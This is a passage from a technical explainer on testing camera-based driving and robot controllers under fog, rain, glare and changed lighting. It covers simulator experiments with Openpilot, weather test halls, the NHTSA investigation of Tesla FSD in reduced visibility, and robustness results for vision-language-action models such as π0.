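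The ranking of conditions was odd too. The car stopped most safely with a low sun straight ahead, and it hit a black saloon at night. With the saloon ahead, the car did better in CARLA's heaviest rain with a little fog than in a clear sunset. Each combination of weather and obstacle had only five runs.

To find the cause, Beck and colleagues divided Openpilot's estimated distance by the true distance. The more Openpilot overestimated the distance, the closer the car came to a collision. Over 45 stops, the correlation between the average ratio and the shortest time to collision was −0.89. They then replayed fixed drives in CARLA under each condition, with no controller and no car, and measured only the distance estimates. The averages from these replays also correlated with the real car's results, at −0.90, but this figure is based on only nine pairs of averages.

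Replays are easy to run, so Beck and colleagues could try many more conditions. In 95 replays with increasing fog, the estimates hardly changed until CARLA's fog setting reached about 40%, then got steadily worse. The researchers predict crashes above about 60%, but this is an extrapolation, because the real car never drove in more than 15% fog. In another 333 replays with different sun positions, the estimates were worst with the sun behind the car and to the right. The researchers attribute this to the shadows of roadside pillars, but unlike Fremont and colleagues with TaxiNet, they did not switch the shadows off to check.

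The experiment shows how rendered weather can affect a real car, but it provides no evidence that the rendered weather is realistic. The images bypassed the windscreen, lens and sensor, where a low sun causes much of its interference. With a physical camera, the sun-ahead condition might have been the most dangerous instead of the safest. The rendered rain also had no effect on the grip of the rollers.

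### Real weather, indoors and on the road

Weather halls test cameras in real rain and fog. THI, a technical university in Ingolstadt, Germany, has an indoor facility called C-ISAFE that produces rain, fog and different levels of sunlight for testing vehicle sensors. Engineers can measure and repeat the conditions in a hall, which is hard to do on a foggy road.

The size of a test hall limits what it can reproduce. If visibility is defined by a 2% contrast threshold, a vehicle 100 m away in fog with 200 m visibility keeps about 14% of its contrast. An engineer can match that contrast at the far end of a 40 m hall by thickening the fog to 80 m visibility, but the vehicle then looks two and a half times as large as it should. A detector may therefore find the vehicle in the hall but miss it outdoors. The hall's height also limits how fast raindrops fall. A big drop that falls at 9 m/s outdoors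 reaches only about 7.5 m/s after falling 5 m from a nozzle, so its streak in the image is a sixth too short.

Photographs from real roads avoid these limits, and some datasets pair each bad-weather picture with a clear one of the same place. The trouble, which led Ghalan and colleagues to reject one such dataset, is that the two pictures come from separate drives. Consider a camera with the 1,200-pixel focal length used earlier. If it passes half a metre further to one side on the second drive, a lane line 10 m ahead moves by 60 pixels, more than three times the line's width. A steering network *should* respond differently, because the car is in a different place. The difference in its response is

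$$\underbrace{h(S(x_1,e_1)) - h(S(x_1,e_2))}_{\text{weather}} \;+\; \underbrace{h(S(x_1,e_2)) - h(S(x_2,e_2))}_{\text{viewpoint}},$$

and the photographs reveal only the sum. An engineer could estimate the size of the second term by also comparing two clear drives along the same road. Leaving a camera in one place while the weather changes removes it completely, but then the test covers only one position.

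### Redrawing a recorded drive

Generative video models can get round the viewpoint problem, because they can change footage of a drive in clear weather to show fog, snow or night while keeping the camera's path. But they learn what such footage usually looks like, and nothing forces them to preserve the object the test depends on. Tremblay and colleagues' network, which turned single dry photographs into rainy ones, added a false reflection of a pole. A video model could similarly erase a distant pedestrian or sharpen a faint lane line.

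If the model erases a pedestrian, the controller appears to fail even though it had no pedestrian to detect. Suppose this error spoils 2% of the clips and the controller truly fails in 0.5% of the others. Four out of five reported failures are then false, and someone has to review every reported failure to find them. It is more dangerous if the model sharpens a lane line, because the controller then passes a test that it would fail in real fog, and nobody reviews the tests it passes.

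As a control, the engineer can have the model redraw the clear drive as a clear drive. If the controller's commands change, the redrawing itself is affecting them. For fog, the engineer can also check the physics wherever the original recording includes distances. In uniform fog, a marking that keeps 55% of its contrast at 20 m would keep about 9% at 80 m. If it keeps 30% at 80 m in the video, the model has drawn the fog only half as dense there as at 20 m.

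A redrawn recording is also open-loop, since the next frame stays the same whatever the controller does. A model that generates each frame in response to the controller's commands closes the loop, but it has to generate views from places the recorded car never went. Any failure found this way is best treated as a candidate to reproduce with a physical camera.

### Conditions met on the road

Accident investigations show which conditions cause problems on the road. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating crashes in reduced visibility involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone and requires the driver to supervise it. The investigation began in October 2024 with four crashes, and NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026 (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway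 Visibility Conditions*, NHTSA, 2026). It now covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, and an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

The suspected defect is in FSD's degradation detection system, which is supposed to detect when the cameras can no longer see well enough and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA has reviewed, this system either missed common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. NHTSA also reports crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

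A late alert is nearly useless at high speed. A driver travelling at 30 m/s who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 101 m to stop, so the warning for a stationary obstacle has to come at least 3.4 seconds before the car would reach it.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, defines reduced visibility as something the vehicle cannot clear, and gives glare, fog and airborne dust as examples. It notes that wipers may deal with ordinary rain, headlights with darkness and exposure control with bright light. This definition doesn't match the conditions in the proofs very well. Ghalan and colleagues covered fog and a low sun, and Li and colleagues' landing contract allowed for glare, but none of the proofs described here included dust.

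In the letter, NHTSA also asks for the greatest distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, along with the visibility or fog density where Tesla has that figure. It asks how long the system takes to recognise each condition and to alert the driver, and which conditions the system can't recognise at all. A verification engineer could use the detection distances and the car's braking performance to work out a safe speed for each fog density.

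NHTSA has not concluded that FSD is defective. Upgrading a case to an engineering analysis means the agency has enough information to suggest a real and significant problem, as Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains. The case was still at that stage in October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), which mentions no outcome.

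Tesla began developing an update to the detection system in June 2024 and found in its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. When it upgraded the case, NHTSA didn't know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. Tesla has also claimed that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the degradation that glare causes. NHTSA noted this claim and asked in its July letter for the tests behind it. Working from the sensor's raw counts could plausibly recover detail that ordinary image processing discards, but it can't recover anything from a pixel that has reached its maximum.

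The crashes don't show how much fog or glare raises the risk either. To measure that, NHTSA would need the miles driven in each condition, but it requested mileage by driving mode and vehicle model. The count of nine may also be too low, because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for such crashes. Outside researchers have little information because nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were either fully redacted or requests from Tesla for redaction, according to Land Line.

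### Large robot controllers under changed light

Many newer robots use vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction as input and output movements. Some VLAs have billions of parameters, but the proofs described earlier cover much smaller networks. The relevance of these proofs to VLAs depends partly on whether size alone makes a controller less sensitive to lighting.

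In *RoboChallenge*, Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025) describe their fleet of real robot arms, on which other researchers can test models over the internet. They report that changes in background or environment don't alter the results much. They deliberately leave the day-to-day lighting and the slow drift of the camera mounts uncontrolled, because they think a good model should tolerate such disturbances.

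Their published evidence for this is thin. They manually altered the images from one moment of a typical run and found that the models' outputs stayed largely the same. This tested the networks' response at a single moment and doesn't show whether the robot would still have finished its task. Their other results suggest that an effect of lighting would be hard to spot, because the success rate has changed from 0% to 100%, or the reverse, between tests with the same model, task and props. Much of that variation depended on how the human tester placed the objects.

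"Largely the same" may also not be close enough. Guo and colleagues added noise to the commands of π0, an open-weight VLA, in simulated household tasks. Noise of 2.5% of the permitted range cut its success rate to 52.4%, and noise of 5% made it fail completely. A change in lighting that shifts the commands by a few percent could therefore matter, although a steady shift may not do the same harm as random noise.

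The same researchers also altered the images and the simulated lighting. The table gives success rates in percent for π0 and for a version they trained to withstand disturbances.

| Change | π0 | π0 with robust training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 95.5 |
| Lighting in the scene | 94.3 | 95.6 |
| Motion blur | 93.7 | 95.5 |
| Shifted image | 74.6 | 92.7 |
| Rotated image | 73.3 | 94.4 |
| Altered colours | 61.7 | 69.5 |

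π0's performance hardly changes in the lighting row, but it fails more than a third of the time in the colour row. Since a change of lamp or a camera's colour correction also alters colours, the conclusion depends on how the engineer models "different light" in $E$. Shifting and rotating the image, which roughly simulates a slipped camera, reduced performance considerably, but robust training recovered most of the loss.

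Real lighting changes affected π0's performance more than simulated ones. Guo and colleagues trained π0 on a real arm with 25 demonstrations per task, after which it succeeded every time in undisturbed conditions. They then added a neon light, and attribute some of the failures they observed to the severe change in illumination. They report success rates only for all disturbances combined, including faulty motors and misheard instructions. On one task, the combined rate was 37.5% with 25 demonstrations and 65% with 100, compared with 92.5% and 95% after robust training.

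Sharma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control*, isolate the effect of lighting. They trained controllers for a robot with two arms and dexterous hands only under the laboratory's usual lighting. They then added a lamp that cast shadows across the workspace, or dimmed the existing lights. The success rates below, in percent, are for controllers that use the team's own image network, trained on 32,041 hours of video of people using their hands.

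| Task | Usual light | Extra lamp | Dimmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispensing soap | 100 | 94 | 75 |
| Turning on a lamp | 75 | 25 | 33 |
| Folding shorts | 69 | 35 | 21 |
| Average | 81 | 51 | 43 |

With 12 trials per task, the drop from 81% is too large to be a fluke, but the difference between the extra lamp and the dimmed lights could be. (Some of the figures aren't whole numbers of successes out of 12, so the scoring presumably gave partial credit.) Another image network, MVP, did far worse, with its average falling from 52% to 6% under the extra lamp. A good score in one light is evidently a poor guide to the score in another, since MVP almost matched the researchers' own network on the soap task in the usual light, at 94%, but scored only 8% with the lamp on.

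The disagreement with RoboChallenge may be partly due to training data. Yakefu and colleagues provide up to 1,000 demonstrations per task, while Sharma and colleagues used at most 200, all recorded in the same light. A larger set recorded over many days probably includes some variation in daylight. Recording the brightness of each RoboChallenge run and comparing success rates on bright and dim days would test this. None of the three groups deliberately moved a physical camera, so any results they have on camera position come from edited images.

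These figures also measure task success, not safety. A robot that folds a pair of shorts but hits someone on the way counts as a success, and one that gives up without harming anyone counts as a failure. To assess safety with such experiments, the researchers would have to record collisions and excessive force separately.

### Can the proofs reach a large controller?

VLAs are hard to verify for reasons beyond their size. π0 starts from random numbers and refines them into a sequence of commands, so the same image can lead to different movements. A proof has to cover those random numbers as well as the weather, and they are unbounded, like Gaussian sensor noise. Perception contracts are also hard to apply, because a controller that goes straight from images to movements doesn't output a position estimate to compare with the true position.

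Ghalan and colleagues trained small networks to imitate larger ones and verified the small ones. In principle, such a proof could extend to the large network. If the two networks' commands never differ by more than $\varepsilon$, and the small network's command stays within $B$ of a safe reference, then the large network's command stays within $B + \varepsilon$ of that reference. But comparing the networks on even a million images can't establish $\varepsilon$ for a continuous range of fog. That would require a limit on their difference between those images, and computing it means analysing the large network.
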